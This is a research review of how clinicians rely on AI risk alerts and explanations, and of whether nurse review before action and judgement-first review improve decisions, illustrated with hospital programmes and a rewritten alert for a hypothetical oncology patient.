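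Citations are supposed to make generated text easier to check, because the reader can see the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

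Their judgement of the passages went with a large difference in what they did next:

| Situation | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Apparent support was associated with more deference to both right and wrong answers, as the persuasion hypothesis predicts. This pattern also appeared among physicians who had to assess every passage. The danger seems to come from passages that cover the right disease or drug but don't establish the particular claim.

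But the researchers didn't assign good and bad passages at random, and the lower row includes only 48 decisions. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have rated its sources more generously. The experiment also had no group that saw answers without citations, so it can't show whether removing the citations would have prevented any of the 15 reversals in the bottom right cell.

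*AI Consilium* (2026) cites similar work by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations generated by a language model increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained substantial errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent writing causes this effect but found no study that had tested it directly. A fair test would give nurses the same facts and the same wrong flag, once as a fluent paragraph and once as a plain list.

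### Why the results conflict

Jackson and colleagues found the same disagreement across their wider review. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. The intensive-care study recorded shifts in dose, the radiology experiment mainly measured overall accuracy, and the dermatology experiment also counted reversals of correct answers, so their results aren't directly comparable.

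The explanations also varied in how well a reader could check them. A radiologist can compare a sentence about a scan with the scan, but a doctor who reads that heart rate was an important input to a dosing model has nothing to compare that claim with, because it describes the model and not the patient. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review in which explanations increased trust when they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, but had no effect on trust or reduced it when they were confusing or badly matched to the task.

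Ruth's list of factors is clear, concise and clinically relevant, so that evidence suggests it would be persuasive. Whether readers can also check it depends on what appears beside each factor. In the Ohio State exercise, annotations marking the relevant data did not protect participants from misleading predictions, so pointing to the evidence may not be enough.

### Instructions and descriptive flags

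A clinic can also change what the alert requires of its reader. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency. For each, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers asked them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

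The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. One group received no AI advice. The others received advice from either an unbiased language model or one they had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

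Without AI, the clinicians showed no significant bias. With the biased model's instructions, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. With the biased model's flags, neither difference was significant. Non-experts responded similarly.

The researchers also estimated how much the model's suggestion raised the odds of a police call. The last column converts their odds ratios into percentages, assuming clinicians would call the police in 40% of cases where the model hadn't suggested it.

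| What clinicians saw | Odds ratio | Police calls when the model suggested them |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, unbiased model | 2.74 | 65% |
| Instruction, biased model | 2.82 | 65% |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 51% |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 | 37% |

The biased model's flags had no detectable influence on clinicians. The unbiased model's flags did, but apparently less than its instructions, so descriptive wording may weaken good advice as well as bad. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because the model raised them unreasonably often. That would be encouraging for clinics with many false flags, but this explanation is a guess they made after seeing the results.

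This gives only limited support for descriptive wording in risk alerts. The study measured unequal treatment, not whether each decision was right, so it doesn't show that flags led to better decisions. The task was also very different from a navigator's work. More importantly, "high risk of emergency visit" is already a description, much like "flagged for risk of violence". The experiment is a reason not to add "refer to the urgent clinic", but it doesn't show that a nurse will handle the remaining description well. Predictions shown as percentages, with no instruction attached, misled nursing students at Ohio State.

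The preprint *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* complicates the case against instructions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care physicians difficult sepsis cases with 14 to 16 possible treatment plans, all of which a panel of five specialists had already rated. The physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the less direct formats to protect physicians' own reasoning.

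| Advice | Best-rated plan chosen | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did significantly better than those shown options to avoid, even though the recommendations were often poor. No format differed significantly from having no advice. Physicians given a single recommendation sometimes copied a poor one, but they also often chose a plan one step away from it, for example by accepting the suggested fluids and changing the vasopressors. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring plans were far more likely to be among the best than plans further away.

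The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. A list of treatments to avoid is still advice about what to do, so Sivaraman and colleagues did not test a plain description of the patient's risk. Their physicians could also follow part of a recommendation, while someone choosing between the police and an ambulance could only accept or reject it. A less direct format may also take more effort to interpret. Conflicting options frustrated several physicians, and 23 wrote that they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

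A navigator can adapt an instruction somewhat. If the text is "refer today", she can phone first or bring forward Ruth's next appointment. But an instruction in a work queue often comes with a button that carries it out, which makes the choice closer to yes or no. For a flag that is usually false, leaving out the instruction seems the safer default. The evidence for this is modest, and no published experiment appears to have compared risk alerts with and without an instruction among the nurses who review them.

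### What clinicians ask of a score

Clinicians' requests can suggest what to put in the alert instead. In *Be Really Careful about That*, Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025) showed seven physicians and eight nurses or nurse practitioners prototype displays of an early warning score for hospital patients, and interviewed them about what they found useful.

Clinicians repeatedly mentioned trends. One physician would worry less about a high score that was falling than about one that was rising. The useful period depended on the job, with about eight hours suggested for an emergency department and three days for intensive care. A navigator who follows outpatients would presumably need weeks. One of the oncology nurses Nicholson interviewed also wanted to see the trend before an alert.

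Patient context can change the meaning of a normal-looking number. A physician described a colleague who sent home a patient with an oxygen level of 100%, not knowing that the patient was on supplemental oxygen. Ruth's emergency visit, by contrast, looks alarming until the navigator knows the reason for it.

The age of the data mattered because a score can look current even when some of its inputs are old. One physician liked the idea of greying out laboratory results more than 18 or 24 hours old. Others wondered whether the score could account for treatment they had just given. In a cancer clinic, where blood tests may be weeks apart, a date beside each value would be more useful than greying out old results.

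The clinicians were less interested in exactly how the model calculated the score. Several wanted a rough idea of which factors mattered, especially those they could do something about. One physician noted that if age made up 95% of the score, there would be nothing to change. Another said that text under a heading such as "why this score is three" describes the model, while the same text without that heading can look like advice on what to worry about in the patient. This distinction applies directly to Ruth's alert.

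These preferences come from a small group with experience of hospital critical care, and Butler and colleagues did not test whether any display improved decisions. Ratings matched behaviour poorly in the prescribing experiments, so a popular display could still increase deference.

### Rewriting Ruth's alert

Suppose the clinic's present alert reads:

> **HIGH RISK: emergency visit.** Refer to urgent clinic today. Reasons: low albumin, weight loss, recent emergency visit.

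A version that the navigator could check might read:

> Ruth Hallam, 67, is in week 5 of chemotherapy for colon cancer. Her estimated chance of an emergency visit within 60 days is 24%, up from 12% four weeks ago and above the flag threshold of 20%. Of 100 patients with a flag, about 26 had an emergency visit and 74 did not. Her estimate rose partly because she had an emergency visit three weeks ago for a cut hand (open note). Without this visit, it would be about 16%, below the threshold. Two other changes between six weeks ago and nine days ago also raised it: her albumin fell from 3.7 to 3.1 g/dL, and her weight fell from 68 to 64 kg. The model has no information about her symptoms since her last appointment or her help at home.

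Some of these changes have more behind them than others:

| Change | Basis |
|---|---|
| Removes the instruction to refer | Adam and colleagues found less influence from a biased model without instructions. Untested for nurses' risk alerts, and Sivaraman and colleagues found a benefit from direct advice over options to avoid. |
| Replaces "high risk" with 24% and the threshold | Untested as a remedy. Percentages still misled participants at Ohio State. |
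| Shows how often flags prove false | Untested. Nagendran and colleagues note that their own advice carried no measure of certainty. |
| Gives dates and earlier values | Clinicians asked Butler and colleagues for these. Effect on decisions untested. |
| Gives the reason for the visit and the estimate without it | Follows from the argument about cheap checks. Untested, though Jacobs and colleagues' results are a warning about bare lists of features. |
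| Uses the heading "What raised the estimate" | One physician's distinction in the display study. Untested. |
| Lists what the model lacks | Responds to clinicians' questions about what a score takes into account. Untested. |

The new alert takes longer to read, which is a problem when ten other flags are waiting. The cut hand is listed first because it is the only factor that could overturn the flag by itself, and a navigator who stops reading there will still have seen it. The last line gives her a question to ask on the phone.

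## Nurse review before action in working programmes

Rewording Ruth Hallam's alert helps only if her navigator checks it before anyone acts on it. Many hospitals require this check. **Review before action** means a clinician must assess a flagged patient's case before anyone changes the patient's care. The rule's effect depends on how willing the reviewer is to reject a flag.

### What review can catch

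Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and 50 of them are heading for harm. The software flags 40 of the 50, along with 95 of the other 950. Its positive predictive value is 30%, slightly better than that of the oncology models described earlier. A careful reviewer rejects 76 of the false flags and, by mistake, 4 of the true ones. A deferential reviewer rejects 19 false flags and no true ones. Both spend six minutes on each flag.

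| | No review | Deferential review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the clinic acts on | 135 | 116 | 55 |
| Needless actions | 95 | 76 | 19 |
| Patients left without help | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Time spent on review | None | 13.5 hours | 13.5 hours |

In the same 13.5 hours, the careful reviewer prevents four times as many needless actions as the deferential reviewer, but she also leaves four more patients without help. A clinic that counted only missed patients would therefore prefer the deferential reviewer.

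Whether careful or deferential review is worthwhile depends on the action. If it is a 20-minute phone call, calling all 135 flagged patients takes 45 hours. Careful review and the resulting 55 calls take about 32 hours. Deferential review and its 116 calls take about 52, so the clinic would save time by dropping that review and calling everyone. If the action is a course of antibiotics, the 76 needless courses that careful review prevents could matter much more than the hours. Requiring nurses to review flags doesn't ensure that they review them carefully, though some measures, such as judgement-first review, are intended to make that more likely.

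Neither reviewer can help the 10 patients the software did not flag, because they never appear in the queue. Finding each one among the other 865 charts would take nearly nine hours, compared with about 20 minutes for each true case among the flagged charts. A clinic concerned about these patients can lower the threshold, which lengthens the queue, or make sure that nurses and patients can raise a concern without a flag. The Huntsman model flagged only about one in five of the encounters that led to an emergency visit, so even perfect review of its flags would have missed most of them.

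### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California run a programme called the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, the software estimates how likely each patient on an ordinary ward is to deteriorate within 12 hours, meaning an unplanned move to intensive care or death on the ward. It issues an alert when the risk reaches 8%. A patient at that threshold therefore has about a 92% chance of not deteriorating in the next 12 hours.

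At two pilot hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on dashboards. For the wider rollout, Kaiser took the scores off the ward staff's screens to limit alert fatigue and sent the alerts to specially trained nurses who work remotely. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe what happens next:

1. The remote nurse reads the patient's chart.
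2. She contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who has no regular patients of her own.
3. The rapid response nurse carries out a structured assessment of the patient and contacts the physician.
4. The physician can start a rescue plan, which may include a move to intensive care, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.
5. The remote nurse keeps following the patient's chart to make sure that staff complete the programme's steps.

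Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*, add that the two nurses review the case together and that there are about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or roughly two a day at each.

It is less clear how often the remote nurse stops an alert. Kaiser Permanente says on its research division's website that these nurses decide whether anyone on site needs to intervene. Escobar and colleagues describe the chart review and the call that follows, but do not report how many alerts ended at the review. Without that number, nobody outside Kaiser can tell whether its remote nurses tend to review alerts carefully or defer to them.

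Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in turn between August 2016 and January 2019, which gave the researchers a comparison group. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient's score would have triggered an alert but the hospital had no programme yet. In the 30 days after the alert, 15.8% of patients died with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the relative risk was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimate that the programme prevented about 520 deaths a year. They also checked whether deaths rose among patients without alerts, who might have received less attention from staff, and found no increase.

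The study compared the whole programme with ordinary care. The hospitals gained a risk score, remote nurses, standard staffing for rapid response, palliative care procedures and staff training, and any of these could have saved lives. The researchers found no clear change in how often staff measured vital signs or in the treatments they gave, so they couldn't identify how the programme worked. They also couldn't rule out the effect of a general change in hospital culture.

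The two pilot hospitals came close to providing the missing comparison, because clinicians there saw the scores without a remote nurse in between. But their procedures differed in other ways, and the researchers left both hospitals out of the main analysis. Including them gave similar overall results, but this doesn't show what the remote nurse contributed.

At the 8% threshold, Kaiser's model catches 49% of deteriorations, so a review of alerts can't reach the other patients who deteriorate. The published percentages imply about 11,000 deaths in hospital among the ward patients in the study, and about half of the patients who died had never reached the threshold. The remote nurses couldn't have prevented those deaths, however carefully they reviewed alerts. Some of the deaths were probably expected, so better software wouldn't have prevented all of them.

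Of the nurses in these programmes, Kaiser's remote nurses have the job most like a navigator's. They work from a chart and cannot see the patient, but a colleague can be at the bedside within minutes, whereas Ruth's navigator has a telephone and an urgent clinic.

### COMPOSER at UC San Diego

At UC San Diego Health, the nurse caring for the patient screens the alert. COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead, began sending alerts to nurses in two emergency departments in December 2022. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) explain that nurses open patients' charts often, whereas a physician with 15 to 20 patients might not open the right chart in time to see the alert.

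In about 55% of cases, nurses responded to the alert by saying they would notify the physician immediately. They could also choose to answer that they suspected no infection, or that tests or treatment for sepsis were already in progress. They closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, so alert fatigue was unlikely, but nurses also had few chances to learn how accurate the software was.

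The researchers studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 deaths.

More than half of that estimate depends on a predicted rise in deaths that did not happen. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points, or about nine lives. The prediction may be right, because it allows for changes in the patients and the season, but relying on it makes the result less certain than an observed fall of 1.9 points would be. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites.

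The study is one of the few to show what happens when a nurse rejects a true flag. Every patient in it turned out to have sepsis, so "no infection suspected" was usually wrong in hindsight. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, the researchers' model predicts antibiotics 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse gave that answer and 7.7 hours if she said she would notify the physician. The answer probably didn't cause the whole delay, because patients whose infections are hard to see tend to get antibiotics late whoever reviews the alert.

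The study did not measure whether nurse review reduced needless actions, as careful review should. Boussina and colleagues did not examine patients without sepsis, so they can't count the false flags that nurses rejected or the people who received antibiotics they didn't need. The comparison also had no period in which the same alerts went straight to physicians, so it tested COMPOSER and the nurses' screening together, in a hospital system with a strong interest in sepsis.

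Some of the screening takes place before nurses see anything. COMPOSER marks a case as indeterminate when the patient's data look too unlike its training data, and the researchers say this cut false alarms by 75% in earlier work. In the later version described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a language model evaluates 19 possible conditions when a score falls in an uncertain range, including several that resemble sepsis, such as heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. This should leave nurses with fewer false alarms, but it could also make them less careful if they assume the software has already ruled out other causes.

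### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital gave the screening to nurses from outside the emergency department. Its Sepsis Watch model estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, more than 20% of adults admitted through the emergency department meet Duke's definition of sepsis, and nearly 68% of sepsis cases begin in the first 24 hours.

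A web application lists the patients and their risk levels. A rapid response nurse watches the list, reads the charts of those at high risk and phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat. The call lets the nurse explain what she found in the chart, which a forwarded alert doesn't. It also makes her dependent on a physician who may be busy and may never have met her.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the rollout. During the six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. That review also credits the system with better compliance with sepsis care, but the percentages it gives, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours,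 come from before the launch, so they can't show an improvement.

Boussina and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that Duke had not yet reported any effect on patients' outcomes. Researchers have since tested the model's predictions on about 205,000 visits to four emergency departments in another health system, but they did not test the nurses' review. Sepsis Watch shows that a hospital can run this kind of screening every day, but it is not yet good evidence that the screening helps.

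### Cancer clinics

The closest outpatient example to Ruth's clinic is Northwest Medical Specialties, a cancer practice in Washington State, where nurse case managers and navigators reviewed patients flagged by Jvion's software. One evaluation, co-written by Jvion employees, compared referrals to palliative care before and after the practice began using the software. Apart from the conflict of interest, a rise in referrals is hard to interpret because the reviewers could have found patients who needed palliative care or referred whomever the software flagged.

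In SHIELD-RT, the Duke radiotherapy trial mentioned earlier, researchers randomly assigned the 311 high-risk courses of treatment to the usual weekly check-up or to two check-ups a week. During treatment, 22.3% of patients on the usual schedule needed an emergency visit or hospital admission, compared with 12.3% of those with the extra check-ups, or roughly one fewer patient for every ten flagged.

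The control group also shows how accurate the flags were, because these patients received only ordinary care. About 78% of their flags were false.

Patients in SHIELD-RT got extra check-ups based on their score and random assignment, without a nurse first judging each flag. The trial therefore supports acting directly on flags when the action is as mild as another appointment, but it doesn't show whether nurse review would have improved the programme. A reviewer as good as the invented clinic's careful one would send only about 36 of every 100 flagged patients for extra check-ups and might keep nine-tenths of the benefit, but nobody has shown that oncology nurses can choose that well from a chart.

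### The cost of waiting

The main argument against having a nurse review alerts before anyone acts on them is delay. Every flagged patient has to wait for the review, including those who need help. In the invented clinic, a nurse who reviews carefully denies help to 4 patients by mistake, and the review delays help for another 36.

The chart may take six minutes to read, but the alert can sit unopened for much longer. A two-hour wait uses up half of COMPOSER's longest warning and a sixth of Kaiser's 12 hours. Escobar and colleagues point out that Kaiser's alerts don't require an immediate response, which made remote review practical. Kaiser also staffs the review around the clock. A hospital that reviewed alerts only in office hours would lose most of the benefit of a 12-hour warning issued in the evening.

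For Ruth's clinic, a two-hour wait hardly matters when the risk is measured over 60 days. Waiting over a weekend might matter, because the 60-day risk includes the risk of an emergency tomorrow. If emergency visits were spread evenly over the 60 days, about 4% would happen in the first weekend, between Friday evening and Monday morning. The share is probably higher for patients who are already getting worse. This is a reason to have someone look through Friday's flags before going home, but it hardly justifies skipping the review.

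Removing nurse review doesn't guarantee a fast response either. Escobar and colleagues cite a hospital that automated a standard early warning score and found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. There were too many alerts, and the ward nurses largely ignored them.

### Alerting the rapid response team directly

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey prioritised speed by sending alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending physician. The index is a score that updates every 15 minutes and is built into a widely used electronic record system. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes three bands, with red for scores of 60 or higher.

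Automatic rules do some of the screening that a nurse would otherwise do. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the software holds back a notification if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert within the past six hours. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a similar tool that pages staff automatically and then silences further pages about that patient for six hours. Rules like these don't delay the first alert, but they can't account for a note about a cut hand, and a fixed pause could prevent staff from being alerted if a patient gets much worse in the second hour.

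Thomas Nahass and colleagues published their evaluation of the RWJBarnabas programme in *NEJM AI* in 2026. It covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% after it, a drop of 4.5 percentage points. After adjustment for risk, the odds ratio was 0.82, equivalent to a fall from 23.1% to about 19.8%. Adjusting for differences between the patients therefore removes around a quarter of the raw improvement.

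The programme was less automated than it might seem. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes a system that automatically activated the response team. But the team's activations rose from 25.3% of high-risk patients' hospital stays to 37.5%, so most of these stays still had no activation. The rules that hold back notifications may account for some of the stays without one, and the team probably also looked at some notifications and decided not to go. If so, RWJBarnabas kept human review but gave it to people who could treat the patient as soon as they had finished.

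The evaluation can't show whether leaving out a separate nurse review helped. No nurse screened the same alerts in the earlier period, and the programme also brought staff education, alerts in the patient's record and greater awareness of deterioration. The researchers credit the combination of changes.

Another hospital used the same index with a different procedure. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a score above a threshold triggered an alert and a joint procedure for nurses and physicians on four general medicine units. The study compared patients just above the threshold with similar patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The intervention cut the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

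This is a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison, but it tests the alert and the procedure together. Its outcome measure also makes the study hard to compare with RWJBarnabas. One study counts a rapid response call as part of the harm to be prevented, while the other reports an increase in these calls as a sign that patients were getting help. A hospital that measured only these calls could therefore judge the same programme a success or a failure, depending on which interpretation it used.

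Randomised evidence for alerting a response team directly is older and less encouraging. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* reports a 2014 trial in which software generated alerts for 571 patients on eight medical units. The researchers sent some of the alerts to the response team and hid the others. Transfers to intensive care were almost the same, at 17.8% with alerts sent and 18.2% with alerts hidden. Escobar and colleagues note that patients in the alert group had shorter stays but were no less likely to die in hospital. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths, and the software is now old. Still, the trial's design separates the effect of sending an alert from the effects of other changes that come with launching a programme.

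### CONCERN, a score without a gate

The CONCERN trial showed a score to the whole care team without requiring anyone to review it. The software searches the record for signs that nurses are worried, such as more frequent assessments or extra notes. It shows the score as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, where nurses, physicians and other prescribers can see it. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and clinicians can open it to see what the score is based on. The hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to a patient who gets worse.

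Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the CONCERN score or continue as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was 35.6% lower on units with the score (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), and the average stay fell from 7.2 days to 6.6. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial later appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

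Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%. Rossetti and colleagues think these transfers likely contributed to the benefit, since patients may have reached intensive care while treatment could still help. But some of the extra transfers may have been unnecessary, and the trial can't distinguish those from the helpful ones.

The transfers also complicate the result for deaths, because the analysis counted only the first bad event in a patient's stay. A patient who moved to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer and not as a death, so more transfers could reduce recorded deaths without saving anyone. At the usual-care rate, the units with the score would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths as first events, but they had 505 transfers and 181 deaths. Even if all 58 of the extra transferred patients had died, that would explain less than half of the gap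 in deaths. By this rough count, the benefit looks real, but it may be smaller than 35.6%.

Of the programmes described here, CONCERN has the strongest evidence that showing clinicians a score can help without compulsory review. The trial doesn't show that review is unnecessary, because no group had both the score and a required review. The score also differs from most risk alerts. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that it depends on nurses' own decisions about whom to watch more closely. A nurse who trusts a red icon may partly be trusting her own or a colleague's earlier judgement, which may do less harm. The trial excluded oncology units, and such a model would have much less data if it relied on a navigator's occasional phone calls.

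### Does the review itself help?

It is tempting to compare the programmes that have nurse screening with those that don't.

| Programme | Does a nurse screen the alert first? | Comparison | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Yes, remotely | Hospitals before and after a staggered launch | Relative risk 0.84 |
| COMPOSER | Yes, in the emergency department | Before and after, against a predicted rate | Relative risk about 0.83 |
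| RWJBarnabas | No | Before and after | Odds ratio 0.82, a relative risk of about 0.86 |
| CONCERN | No | Randomised units | Hazard ratio 0.64 |
| 2014 response team trial | No | Randomised, with some alerts hidden | No difference found |

The first three results are very close, but they don't show that nurse review makes no difference, because the patients, alerts and staffing all differed. More importantly, deaths are a poor measure of nurse review, because a careful reviewer mainly prevents needless actions. A programme whose nurses stopped most false flags could have the same death rate as one whose nurses stopped none. None of these evaluations reports how many needless actions the review prevented.

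*Multicenter Impact of a Real Time Early Warning System on Mortality* evaluated eCART, a warning score that seven hospitals introduced with set procedures for ward nurses and response teams. Deaths among patients with high scores fell by 42%, and greater compliance with the procedures was associated with better results. This could mean the nurses' part of the programme matters. But wards that follow procedures closely may also have more staff or better managers, and compliance doesn't measure how well nurses judge alerts.

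Other studies have compared alerts with no alerts. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients in which the software created alerts for a comparison group but didn't send them. The SEPTIC trial of sepsis alerts, described earlier, will show whether it matters who gets the alert, the nurse or the prescriber. But alerting a nurse isn't the same as requiring the nurse to review the case before anyone else acts.

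No published trial appears to have compared the same alerts with and without mandatory nurse review. Such a trial would be fairly simple to design. Hospital units or clinics using the same software and threshold would be randomly assigned to send flags either straight to the team that acts or to a nurse first. Both groups would need the same training and number of staff, or the trial would again be testing several changes at once.

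The researchers would have to count needless actions, rejected true flags and time to treatment as well as deaths. To find the rejected true flags, they would have to follow every flagged patient, including those whose flags the nurse dismissed. They could measure the effect on needless actions quite quickly. In the invented clinic, careful review cuts the share of false flags acted on from 100% to 20%, a difference that would be obvious after a few hundred flags. An effect on deaths would take far longer to detect and could go either way, since review can spare some patients a harmful treatment but delay treatment that others need.

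## Ways to make a review more independent

A clinic can require Ruth Hallam's navigator to open her chart and click "reviewed" before anyone refers her. But the navigator knows the software's answer before she starts reading, so her click shows only that she opened the chart, not that she would have noticed a false flag.

### Why a required click is not a check

People who have seen an answer tend to look for facts that support it. A flagged patient's chart nearly always contains some, because the software calculated the score from the same chart. Suppose 26 of 100 flagged patients will go to the emergency department, and the charts of 90% of those 26 and 80% of the other 74 contain at least two worrying facts. A navigator who confirms each flag as soon as she finds two worrying facts will confirm about 23 true flags and 59 false ones. Her review takes ten hours at six minutes a chart, but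 only 28% of the flags she confirms are true, compared with 26% of all the flags.

Nurses' medication checks show how a compulsory check can become a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observation and interview study in children's units, describes a rule that two registered nurses must sign for each medicine. The nurses satisfied the rule through primed checking, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second. The study calls this process "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole check on an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She is partly right, since most repeat checks find nothing, but a dose that was wrong on Wednesday would get through in the same way. A navigator who sees Ruth's flag for the fourth week running will also be tempted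 not to repeat the whole review.

Seeing the software's answer can also make a reviewer more confident without giving her new evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave their reasons for any changes. They were about as likely to change a rating because they had overlooked a finding as because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI.

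### Judgement-first review

In a judgement-first review, the clinician records an opinion before seeing the software's output. Ruth's navigator would open the chart with the score and explanation text hidden, write down whether she would call Ruth and why, and then reveal the score. She could still change her mind, but the record would show the change.

The idea predates today's language models. Psychologists call the tendency to stay close to a first answer anchoring, and designers call steps that make people think before accepting an answer cognitive forcing. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) examined how ophthalmologists viewed ways of reducing anchoring on AI advice. As its title suggests, an obvious objection is that such steps take time clinicians may not have.

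In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared answering before and after seeing an AI's analysis. Seventy US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then saw the model's analysis and a comparison of the two opinions. The other 27 saw the model's analysis before answering. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

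| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between physicians who saw the AI first and those who answered first could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a gap of about 10 points. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers a patient's care depends on. Answering first seems to have reduced the benefit physicians got from good advice.

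That result is weaker evidence against judgement-first review than it appears. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, and the model alone scored 12 points higher than the physicians' first answers, so following it was usually sensible. Under those conditions, any step that makes people keep their own opinions will tend to lower their scores, even if it also protects them from the model's errors. The trial therefore shows the drawbacks of judgement-first review more clearly than its benefits. About three in four oncology flags are false, so a nurse's own opinion should be worth keeping more often there.

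Clinicians who record an opinion first can still be swayed by wrong advice. In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after the physicians saw the AI's output. Physicians also answered first in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, but they kept only 64.6% of their correct answers when the model was wrong (95% confidence interval 51.0 to 78.4). That experiment had no comparison group that saw the model's answer first, so the loss might have been larger without this step.

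Physicians who answered first took an average of only 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds, or about 15%, when Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who hadn't always followed the instructions. If a navigator's six-minute chart review also took 15% longer, Ruth's queue of 11 flags would take about ten more minutes.

All six of those physicians were in the group that was supposed to answer first, and in some of the lapses they gave the model the case without their own answers. This happened in a supervised session, so a busy clinic should expect worse. Even if software enforces the order of the steps, a navigator could type "call" for every patient, without thinking about the case, just to reveal the score.

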